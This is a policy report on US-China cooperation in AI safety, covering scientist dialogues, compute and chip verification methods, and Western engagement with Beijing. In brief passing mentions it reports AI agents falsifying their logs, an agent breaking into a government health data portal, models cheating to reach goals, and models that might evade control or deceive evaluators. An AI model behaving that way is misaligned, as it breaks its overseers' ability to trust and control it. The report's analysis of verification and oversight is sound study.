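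The talks produced at least one idea that a government used. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a ban on nuclear tests, partly because the Soviet government feared that foreign inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations that would detect underground explosions without inspectors living nearby. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow three such stations on Soviet territory. But the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, so it did not need the stations.

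In the 1960s American scientists argued at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American group that missile defences would push each side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first rejected this, but in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting such defences. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits these contacts with helping to change Soviet thinking. Others give more weight to the cost and poor performance of the defences, and to Moscow's fear of an American system. These explanations are compatible, since the prospect of saving money could have made Soviet leaders more willing to accept the scientists' argument.

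Pugwash had a link to government that the AI dialogues lack. Jerome Wiesner attended its Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. In 1967 Kissinger, also a participant, used two French members to carry an American offer to North Vietnam. The attempt failed, but the US government had considered the members useful as intermediaries.

### Independence, influence and the same few people

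Few Chinese participants can speak independently of the state. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, Xue Lan advises the cabinet, and two signatories of the Shanghai statement work for CAICT. They are unlikely to criticise Beijing's policy in front of foreigners or sign anything their superiors oppose. The organisers treat these ties as an advantage and deliberately arrange meetings with officials. An independent Chinese critic might speak more freely but would have nobody in government to report to. It is hard to tell whether a Chinese signature reflects a scientist's own judgement or an official's permission. Both are useful to know, but only official permission is evidence of policy.

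Western participants such as Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, can say what they like, but no one on the first four lists of signatories is identified as a serving American federal official. Several signatories have held senior government posts, mostly under earlier administrations. The Trump administration can therefore ignore a statement without contradicting anyone who works for it.

American blacklists may also have changed who signs. People from Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) signed in both Beijing and Venice. The US government put both organisations on the Entity List in early 2025, and nobody from either signed in Shanghai that July. BAAI's founding chairman co-authored the Singapore Consensus, so the listings may not be the reason. But if they were, the dialogue lost a leading developer just as its models were becoming more capable.

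A small group of people takes part in these talks, though new people do join. The published lists for the first four IDAIS statements name 58 signatories, six of whom signed all four. Of the 32 who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed before. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who have both signed IDAIS statements, also chair a new international research network, described by the Liu Chao Lab. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum co-wrote both *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues* and the study of cooperation between rivals by Bucknall and colleagues. Some of the research that supports such talks therefore comes from people who organise them. Repeated attendance builds trust, which strangers can hardly do in three days, but a statement signed by people who already agree is weak evidence of what experts in either country think.

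Futurism complained that the Venice statement was detailed about remedies but vague about the risks themselves. This is only partly fair, since the signatories referred readers to the Beijing list. A more basic weakness is that the statements are not binding. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) gives the best answer from the organisers' side. It cites the two intergovernmental summits held by then, and the testing institutes that followed, as proof that states can cooperate on safety despite their rivalry. It asks states to turn the scientists' proposals into agreements and to fund ways of verifying them. Leaving this work to states is reasonable, but someone in each government has to take it up. China's delegation already includes people who can do this. The American side would probably benefit more from bringing an expert from the Commerce Department's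 testing centre to the next meeting than from bringing another Turing Award winner.

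## Technical work that rivals can share

Rivals who work together reveal more about their technology on some tasks than on others. American and Chinese engineers could agree on how to measure the computing power behind a model without learning much about each other's models. To write a joint test of biological-weapons knowledge, they would almost certainly have to share some of that knowledge. The two countries' policy documents give some idea of which tasks both might want to take on.

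### Where the documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents line by line. They marked 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese, and sorted them by the risk or governance method each discussed. They called the overlap on a topic strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases.

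| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, opaque reasoning, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, registration, watermarks, model evaluations, simulated attacks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure to third parties, controls on chips and data, liability, pilot schemes |

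Reliability received a strong score because the US and China define it in nearly the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as the ability to perform as required without failure. China's industry ministry and its think tank CAICT use the word similarly, and a Chinese standard requires developers to test for it. NIST describes transparency as how much a user can find out about a system and its outputs, while Chinese rules require companies to explain, for example, how an app chooses what to recommend. Companies under either political system have to make their products work and explain them to customers.

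Siddiqui and colleagues discuss only the strong and moderate topics, so they do not explain the weak score for privacy. It is probably due partly to the American documents, which had much more on technologies that protect personal data during analysis, and partly to the researchers' focus on documents about AI, which left out China's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law. The United States has no federal equivalent, so a wider sample might have produced a different contrast.

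The low scores for governance matter more for an agreement on frontier AI. To limit large training runs, governments would need chip controls and some disclosure to outsiders, and the documents had little in common on either.

There are also large differences behind some of the moderate scores. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was how much a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, compared with what that person could find on the internet. CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A chatbot that refused to name a poison might pass a content test and still help a chemist fix a failed step in making one.

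The scores depend on the researchers' judgement. Two of them rated each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between the people who coded the passages. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but 22 of the 189 American ones. Another 161 American passages came from the US executive branch, many of them from the Biden order. The study therefore partly compares the American government with Chinese companies. The collection ends in April 2024.

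Later documents support some of the findings. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on making AI systems more robust, controllable and interpretable. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists poor interpretability and weak robustness among AI's technical flaws. The overlap on dangerous capabilities has probably grown. The American plan gave the Commerce Department's testing centre the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and China's governance framework of September 2026 warns of models that deceive evaluators or escape human control.

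The two sides have less common ground in other areas than they once did. Under the Action Plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, which makes bias a poor subject for official talks. Trump also ended the duty to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations when he revoked the Biden order, while China still registers public AI services. If the Center for American Progress is right that Washington has been secretly licensing frontier models, the two systems are more alike than their official rules suggest, but officials cannot easily base joint work on a system they do not acknowledge.

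Privacy may offer more common ground than the 2024 comparison found. The World Internet Conference reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, and that over 60 per cent involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The database behind these figures relies on news articles, so part of the rise may reflect greater press interest in AI.

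### Four dangers in four kinds of work

Joint work can be risky even when rivals share a concern. Bucknall and colleagues see four dangers in doing safety research with a rival, and they rate each danger for four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Enables sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
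| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because the verifier only has to confirm or refute an existing claim, such as that a data centre holds 5,000 chips, and need not discover anything that would improve a model. But engineers who design a check inside a chip may need to know how the chip works, and inspectors may see a data centre's security measures. A partner could also hide a flaw in the verification software and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders who find flaws.

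**Protocols** are written procedures, such as rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They score best because they usually record what both sides already know, and writing them doesn't require access to a rival's system. The main danger is political, since governments and companies can push for standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues regard such abuse as the exception, but they cite telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted through a United Nations agency and that China could then apply to foreign firms.

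In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A shared standard for protecting model weights from theft would fit that aim, and companies could follow it without describing their own defences. But it would not keep non-state actors from getting open-weight models, which include many of China's best. To address those, officials would have to discuss whether developers should publish such models at all, which is a harder subject than preventing theft.

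Rivals could also share work on AI agents. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a United Nations telecommunications initiative on identity for people and AI agents. She thinks Chinese, American and European companies could work together on rules that let agents from different developers interact securely. If the rules required every agent to carry a verifiable identity, they could also help investigators, though an agent that had escaped its developer's control might hide that identity, just as OpenAI's agents falsified their logs.

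**Infrastructure** covers shared software and computers. Testing software is easier to share, and the international network of AI safety institutes has already used two such tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a joint exercise. A shared cluster of chips is riskier because a partner could use it to develop harmful systems or plant a hidden weakness in it, although the other users might notice.

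**Evaluations** measure what a model can do, and some methods for getting its best performance in a test also improve it in ordinary use. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. Joint tests can also require access to a private model. Tests for bias or false statements are less dangerous than tests for hacking or weapons knowledge.

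These ratings are judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to measure benefits. Protocols may look safest partly because a vague protocol changes very little. The rating for verification applies to research on the methods, and using them at a working data centre would expose more.

Experts told VOA in October that they did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices is more modest. Officials will be working on protocols if they describe how they choose tests and who reviews the results, but they will face all the dangers of joint evaluations if they test an unreleased model together.

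### Measuring a training run or testing for weapons knowledge

Suppose that two governments want to confirm that a training run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the revoked Biden order. Engineers can estimate the total with a simple formula:

*C* = *N* × *t* × *s* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *t* the time in seconds, *s* each chip's maximum speed and *u* the share of that speed the run achieved. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If 20,000 of them run for 60 days, they can perform at most about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> at a more realistic 40 per cent of maximum speed.

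An inspector who can confirm the number of chips and the dates of a training run can calculate an upper limit on its computation without seeing the data, code or model. The two sides would still have to settle technical details. For instance, an H100 chip can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the upper limit. The two sides would also need a rule for runs that stop and restart or use several data centres. Engineers could work on these questions with published chip specifications and a small model.

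To test jointly whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the two governments would need specialists to write questions about the steps at which real attempts fail. They would also need correct answers to grade the model against, prompts that draw out its full ability, and probably a version of the model without safeguards. The questions could reveal what a government's weapons experts consider difficult, and the answers could serve as instructions. A developer who wanted a dangerous model could use the scores to track its progress.

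Both governments probably have specialists who already know much of this, so the greater danger may be that it leaks to someone else. Each could reduce that danger by keeping its test questions secret and sharing only its methods, such as how it recruits untrained participants and how much improvement it counts as serious. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test questions private during an evaluation, though each side would still have to trust the hardware.

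The computing check is a less direct measure of danger, since a smaller training run can produce a more dangerous model than a larger one. The biological test measures the danger more directly but reveals more sensitive information. Rivals may therefore have to begin with indirect measures that are safer to use.

### Checking chips, training runs and audits

A limit on training would be easy to evade if a country could use chips that inspectors did not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into finding existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring those in declared data centres. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the weakest part.

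Investigators can find large data centres from building permits, company documents and satellite images, especially of cooling equipment. Epoch AI has identified facilities housing about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. Epoch looked only for large sites, and governments with intelligence agencies could find more.

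Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. With its chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a hidden site of that size would need more than nine months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a country would struggle to hide several such runs a year. But if better methods could produce an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, 1,000 chips could train it in the same time, and satellites might miss them. A group of 750 H100s, about the limit in the November chip rule, would draw less than a tenth of the power that satellites can reliably detect.

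New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and governments could halt production at factories that inspectors could not monitor. They assess only whether this is technically possible. The plan would also need Beijing's agreement to open its own chip factories to inspectors and to accept a system that relies on companies in places friendly to Washington.

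*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could be ready within about a year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters or accredited auditors could use them to establish whether a chip is still in its authorised location, whether its buyer or user is legitimate, and whether anyone is using it for a prohibited purpose.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a digital signature, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore receives a reply that quickly, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network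 may be congested. The check also fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to another device.

Avellar and Grunewald designed their checks to enforce American export controls, though they say the same methods could help monitor international agreements. Beijing has reason to be wary of that use. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers called for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A check that Washington built to enforce its own controls would be hard to present later as neutral, which is a reason for engineers from both countries to design one together. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed devices would work with any kind of AI chip, so neither side would have to reveal how its own chips work.

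Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras inside a declared data centre and measure its power use and network traffic. A training run usually keeps thousands of chips working together and exchanging data for weeks, so its power use and traffic differ from those of a service answering customers' questions. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the operator switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these measures enough to prevent violations at monitored sites, largely because cutting the power always works.

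Verifiers could also rerun part of a training run. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and give the verifier digital fingerprints of each copy, the data and the code. The verifier would later choose some intervals at random, repeat the training and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the intervals are false and the verifier checks 60 of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 per cent. For a run of 1,000 intervals, this check would take about 6 per cent of the computing power used in the original training.

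The verifier needs the actual data and model for the chosen intervals, which a developer would not hand to a rival, so the two sides would have to build a sealed facility that both trusted and that released only the result. Identical training steps can give slightly different results on different chips, so engineers would also have to agree on how large a difference to accept. The method cannot detect a run that the developer never declared.

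Audits of finished models raise a similar problem, because a laboratory might report a safe score from one model and then release another. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular result. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is not yet practical for the largest systems. Mathematical proofs that a language model will always behave safely are even further away.

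| Check | What it could establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | Where large data centres are | In use, unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Chip location | Whether a chip has left its authorised place | Feasible in about a year |
| Production tracking | Where new chips go | Technically feasible, needs access to factories |
| Power and network measurements | Whether activity fits a declaration | Proposed, needs access to data centres |
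| Rerunning parts of training | Whether training records are true | Needs a facility that both sides trust |
| Cryptographic audit | Whether a score belongs to a given model | Impractical for the largest models |

The inspection methods closest to working can reveal where many of the chips are, but not what they are being used for. That might be enough to confirm a declaration of large data centres, but not a promise to avoid a particular kind of training. Inspection makes restraint more attractive only if it catches enough cheating, so a treaty that relied on today's methods should cover only the largest training runs.

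*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that detailed proposals can make discussions about agreements more concrete, but warns that verification research could also guide evaders. A cheat could use a published detection limit to work out how small a site must be to escape notice. But a secret method would be a poor basis for an agreement, because the other side could not check that it worked fairly.

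### What Cold War rivals shared

In the early 1960s, the United States shared nuclear-weapon locks with the Soviet Union. These locks were based on the simple idea that a weapon should not work without a code. Later locks were more complicated and more closely tied to the design of the weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share the technology with China in the early 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

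AI developers could share simple safeguards in the same way. An American laboratory could explain that no agent should be able to change its own permissions, and a Chinese laboratory could build that rule into its own software. A safeguard that depended on how the American laboratory trained its model would be harder to share. If safeguards become more closely tied to model design, as the locks did to warhead design, rivals will find them easier to share early than late.

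The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 offers a model for work on measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. American officials, relying partly on distant seismic readings, had accused Moscow of probable violations. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

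The Americans favoured a method that used a cable buried near the bomb. The speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable indicated the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements. The experiment let both sides compare the methods on the same explosions, and in 1990 they agreed on new verification rules that allowed the treaty to enter into force. But the two governments had already accepted the 150-kiloton limit, so the scientists only had to settle how to measure the explosions, whereas Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a limit for AI training runs.

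A joint test of methods for verifying AI training could be useful even before any treaty. Each country could train a small model with a published design on its own chips, so no chips would cross a border, while the other's engineers used power and network measurements to estimate how much computing the run took. The host would then disclose the true figure, and both sides would learn how large the errors were. They could repeat the exercise with the host trying to hide part of the run.

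The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, shows how rivals can limit what inspectors see. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The host could inspect the aircraft before take-off or insist on supplying its own. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly bring a power meter that both sides had examined and that took only one reading a minute, too few to reveal how the model worked.

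Technical limits did not protect the treaty from political disputes. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and some other areas and withdrew in 2020, and Russia withdrew the following year. China took part in none of these three arrangements, though it accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China would need to help design any similar arrangement for AI from the beginning, since it has no reason to treat American and Soviet practice as its own.

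The two militaries could also share scenarios of hypothetical accidents. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Engineers and retired officers could write such scenarios about invented weapons and publish them. Each side would learn how the other expects machines to fail, without either describing a real system.

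### How much joint research exists

China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and kept its lead, but the figures from Bucknall and colleagues stop at the end of 2022. They therefore cover only a few months after the October 2022 chip controls and miss the surge of interest in AI safety after ChatGPT's release.

Figures for AI research in general suggest that joint work has slowed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021, the smallest annual rise in the period. The paper also found that the share of machine-learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, which it attributes partly to less work between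 China and the United States.

Politics is a plausible cause, but it may not be the only one. The pandemic interrupted travel in 2020. China's research community also grew, and if Chinese scientists publish many more papers with each other, the international share falls even if the number of joint papers stays the same. Safety research could have followed a different course from machine learning as a whole.

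A more recent count, *Whose fairness?* (2026), covers bias in AI systems, a subject related to safety. It found that American researchers had written 13 joint papers with Chinese researchers, compared with 29 with Britons, 17 with Canadians and 14 with Germans. The 13 papers are about 3 per cent of the 389 with an American author. China can rank fourth on bias and first in safety research overall because bias is a narrow field in which Chinese researchers have concentrated on technical questions and generative AI.

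Counts of joint papers are an imperfect measure of cooperation. They usually go by where authors work, so a Chinese citizen at an American university counts as American. They also miss most of what companies learn from their own frontier models and never publish. A decline in joint papers might therefore understate how many Chinese and American researchers still work together, and a rise would not mean that either country's leading laboratories had become more open.

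Verification research would suit the university teams that still cooperate. They could develop ways to measure or rerun training on small open-weight models, using a few rented chips, and publish everything. Such a project would avoid most of the legal barriers to joint research, though a cautious university might still refuse it. Testing the methods on a frontier training run would require company engineers to join, because universities do not have enough chips for one.

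## Britain, the European Union and other Western governments

Other Western governments have some options with China that Washington lacks. The European Union (EU) can legally require Chinese developers who sell there to supply information about their models. Britain is not competing with China for the lead in AI, and it has a testing institute that examines unreleased American models. But so far, most of the talks with Beijing that these governments have made public have dealt with trade, data or general principles rather than dangerous models.

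### Talks with Beijing

Britain has come closest to a working dialogue with China. In March 2025 the Foreign Office minister Catherine West told MPs that officials had been in regular contact with China on AI safety since the 2023 Bletchley summit (Parallel Parliament, *China*, 2025). The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, chaired by Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones of the Foreign Office (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). China sent officials from its planning commission, its science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, all of which had also met the Americans in Geneva a year earlier.

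The results were modest. Both sides supported "sound, safe, and orderly" development and agreed to stay in touch on global governance, carry out a United Nations digital agreement and help developing countries. The Chinese readout mentions no model, test or incident. It lists Britain's science ministry among the participants but does not say whether anyone from the ministry's AI Security Institute attended.

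It is unclear whether the two governments have met again. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026, but the day and month, chairs, agencies and topics all match those of the 2025 meeting, so it may be a misdated account of that first meeting. British officials already know the Chinese Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, because Sun has since taken that post, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

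*How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier* (Singer, 2024) calls AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between the two countries. British ministers' statements on working with China have varied. In November 2025 they chose climate, astronomy, health and farming for joint research and said that other areas "pose more risk", according to the UK government's *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China*. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited Beijing in January 2026, Xi proposed joint research and industrial projects in AI, according to *Beyond differences*, by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026) does not mention AI. But in June 2026 Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper listed AI with trade, finance, energy and climate as areas for more cooperation, according to ECNS's *China, UK pledge deeper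 cooperation at strategic dialogue in Beijing*. Britain may want to discuss AI with China without developing it together, but ministers did not draw that distinction in any of these statements.

France has the most prominent agreement with China. During Xi's state visit in May 2024, he and President Emmanuel Macron issued a declaration on AI and global governance. They promised to promote safe and reliable systems and to address "potential and actual risks", according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). They also agreed that governance should protect personal data and be flexible enough for a fast-changing technology. Zhao's *Highlights of the four joint statements released by China and France* (2024) also lists a promise to improve developing countries' AI abilities. Neither summary mentions a limit on any kind of model,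 a joint test or a date for officials to meet.

French and Chinese officials have kept talking since. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as Xi's envoy and met Macron, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France and China*. That July, Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, discussed AI cooperation with a Chinese vice foreign minister in Shanghai. When Macron visited Beijing in December, Xi spoke of AI as a business opportunity and Macron was willing to work on its governance, according to MLex's *China, France eye closer cooperation on digital trade, new energy, AI* (2025). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement Between the People’s Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025) cites the 2024 declaration in its opening lines but makes no new promise about AI.

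France and China have followed up with more determination on climate than on AI. They issued climate statements in March and December 2025, and a joint working group held its first meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges* (2026). They have not announced a similar group on AI in the two and a half years since the declaration.

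In September 2023, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, met China's Zhang Guoqing in Beijing for a dialogue that covered AI regulation as well as online platforms, data and unsafe products. When EU leaders visited in July 2025, their only joint text with China was on climate (EEAS's *Joint EU-China press statement on climate* (2025)). Germany's 2024 agreements with China cover data transfers and self-driving cars, which matter to its carmakers.

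Canada and Australia do not appear to have a dedicated AI dialogue with China. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to Beijing in January 2026 was mainly about tariffs. Before Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese visited China in July 2025, China's ambassador to Australia suggested extending the two countries' trade agreement to AI, but that proposal was about commerce rather than safety. Australia has more reason than most countries to ask for talks on AI safety, since its government says an OpenAI agent broke into one of its health data portals.

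| Government | Main contact on AI | Level | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Dialogue, May 2025 | Senior officials | In general terms |
| France | Declaration, May 2024 | Presidents | As a principle |
| EU | Digital dialogue, September 2023 | Commission vice-president and vice premier | Through AI regulation |
| Germany | Data and driving agreements, 2024 | Ministers | Not for frontier models |
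| Canada | No dedicated talks known | – | – |
| Australia | No dedicated talks known | – | – |

### The network of testing institutes

Western governments have done more technical work on AI safety with each other than with China. Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its founding text, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry ministry, promises "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance.

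The network's first joint test, in 2024, used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. American, British and Singaporean specialists tested its general knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make up facts about a document it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In a second exercise, published in 2025, institutes tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English. A third exercise that year tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive data and hacking.

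In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflected the members' priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the change as a move towards rigorous, comparable testing. The change also fitted politics in Washington and London, where the governments had already removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

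The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first guide to good practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide explains how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability, keep records and make results comparable. It is meant for independent evaluators and is publicly available, including to readers in Beijing.

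No member seems to have explained publicly why China is absent. One reason is timing. The network grew out of a statement that ten governments and the EU signed at Seoul in May 2024, which China did not join, and the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared only in February 2025. The association is also a network of institutions, so it is not obvious who would represent China. These explanations are incomplete, because the members could have invited China later and Kenya joined without a large testing institute. Politics probably matters more. The Carnegie Endowment lists hawkish attitudes in both China and the United States, and the Trump administration's preference for stressing AI's opportunities, among the obstacles to the association's work abroad. It also thinks Beijing backs the association mainly to get a part in global discussions, which would make membership attractive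 to China but would not guarantee much technical cooperation.

### Four ways to include China

China could become a full member of the network or an observer. Western institutes could instead hold a separate exchange with the Chinese association, or Singapore could organise joint tests. The risks to each side would depend on what the institutes share.

| Option | What Western institutes would expose | What China would expose |
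|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Draft methods, unpublished tests, disagreements among allies | Its testers' methods and some results |
| Observer status | Selected discussions and drafts | Little, unless it offered work of its own |
| Exchange with the Chinese association | Only what they chose to bring | Only what it chose to bring |
| Tests through Singapore | Answers and scores on an agreed test | The same |

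Membership might expose fewer secrets than its opponents fear, because allies already share their most sensitive findings through other channels. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share sensitive reports on AI security through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Canada's institute has also suggested a rule that could work with China, under which evaluators would publish their aims and methods but withhold the details of weapons tests, hacking tests and ways around a model's safeguards.

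The political drawbacks of admitting China to the network would be greater. If the United States left in protest, the network would lose the government with the closest access to American developers. Even if the United States stayed, members might say less in front of a Chinese delegation.

There is still a reasonable case for membership. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests criteria for choosing a core group at summits, including a country's AI abilities and its authority over companies that build the most advanced systems. If the network used the same criteria, China would qualify before most current members. The paper also describes a blended model with a core group and invited guests, which is close to observer status. An observer could attend a session on measurement but not one on hacking. Beijing might dislike this second-class position,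 though its experts would learn more from the discussions than from the published guide.

A separate exchange would be easier to arrange because it would not need a vote by ten members. But Britain would be wise to tell Washington first, since the British institute works closely with its American counterpart. Some of the people are already in touch. The World Internet Conference's November report on frontier AI lists contributors from the British Standards Institution and two French AI safety groups. It calls for "comparable, interpretable and reviewable" evaluations, an aim much like that of the network's guide.

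Singapore could start with something smaller by giving a British team and a Chinese team the same 1,000 requests for help with fraud, half in English and half in Mandarin. Each team would put them to the same open-weight model on its own computers. If one team reported that the model refused 82 per cent and the other 74 per cent, the gap would be too large to be due to chance. The teams would then compare settings and grading rules to find the cause. They would learn how far to trust each other's scores without seeing a private model or a dangerous answer. This is the best of the four options to try first, because it would produce a result even if China never joined anything.

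### Can middle powers act as go-betweens?

Middle powers have some international influence but far less than the United States or China. People who want them to play a larger role say they have expertise, fewer chips to protect and access to both sides. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing both focus on who may have AI models and neglect what the models do. It says Britain could shift the discussion to the models' behaviour because its AI Security Institute has technical credibility. In the week that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public, the institute published research showing that every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach its goal. A Chinese official can discuss that finding without accepting that Chinese models are worse.

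The point about chips is weaker for the EU than for Britain, because Beijing has a dispute over chips with an EU member. The Netherlands restricts sales of ASML's chipmaking machines to China, partly under American pressure.

The main objection is that middle powers do not control the leading AI companies. Britain cannot promise Beijing that an American developer will delay a model. Its institute sees unreleased models under agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could withdraw access if they thought their secrets might reach China. Five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In the same report, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada, but that this should not be seen as weakening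 its relationship with the United States. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that Britain would keep anything important from Washington.

Critics also worry that Beijing will use such talks to divide Western countries. *UK's Keir Starmer visits China as Beijing courts US allies* (Mazumdaru and Hallam, 2026) places Starmer's trip in a series of visits by European leaders. At the June meeting where Cooper offered more cooperation on AI, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked Britain to keep its national security concerns "within reasonable bounds". The request was ordinary diplomacy, but it shows how Beijing could link an AI dialogue to Chinese investment. Allies can best protect themselves by telling each other what they are discussing with Beijing.

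Access does not guarantee influence either. Macron had visited China four times as president by December 2025, and he again failed to persuade Xi to press for peace in Ukraine, as RSIS's *France–China Relations* (2025) points out. Ukraine is a much harder subject than a test of AI safeguards, but Macron may still struggle to get a difficult message about AI across to Xi.

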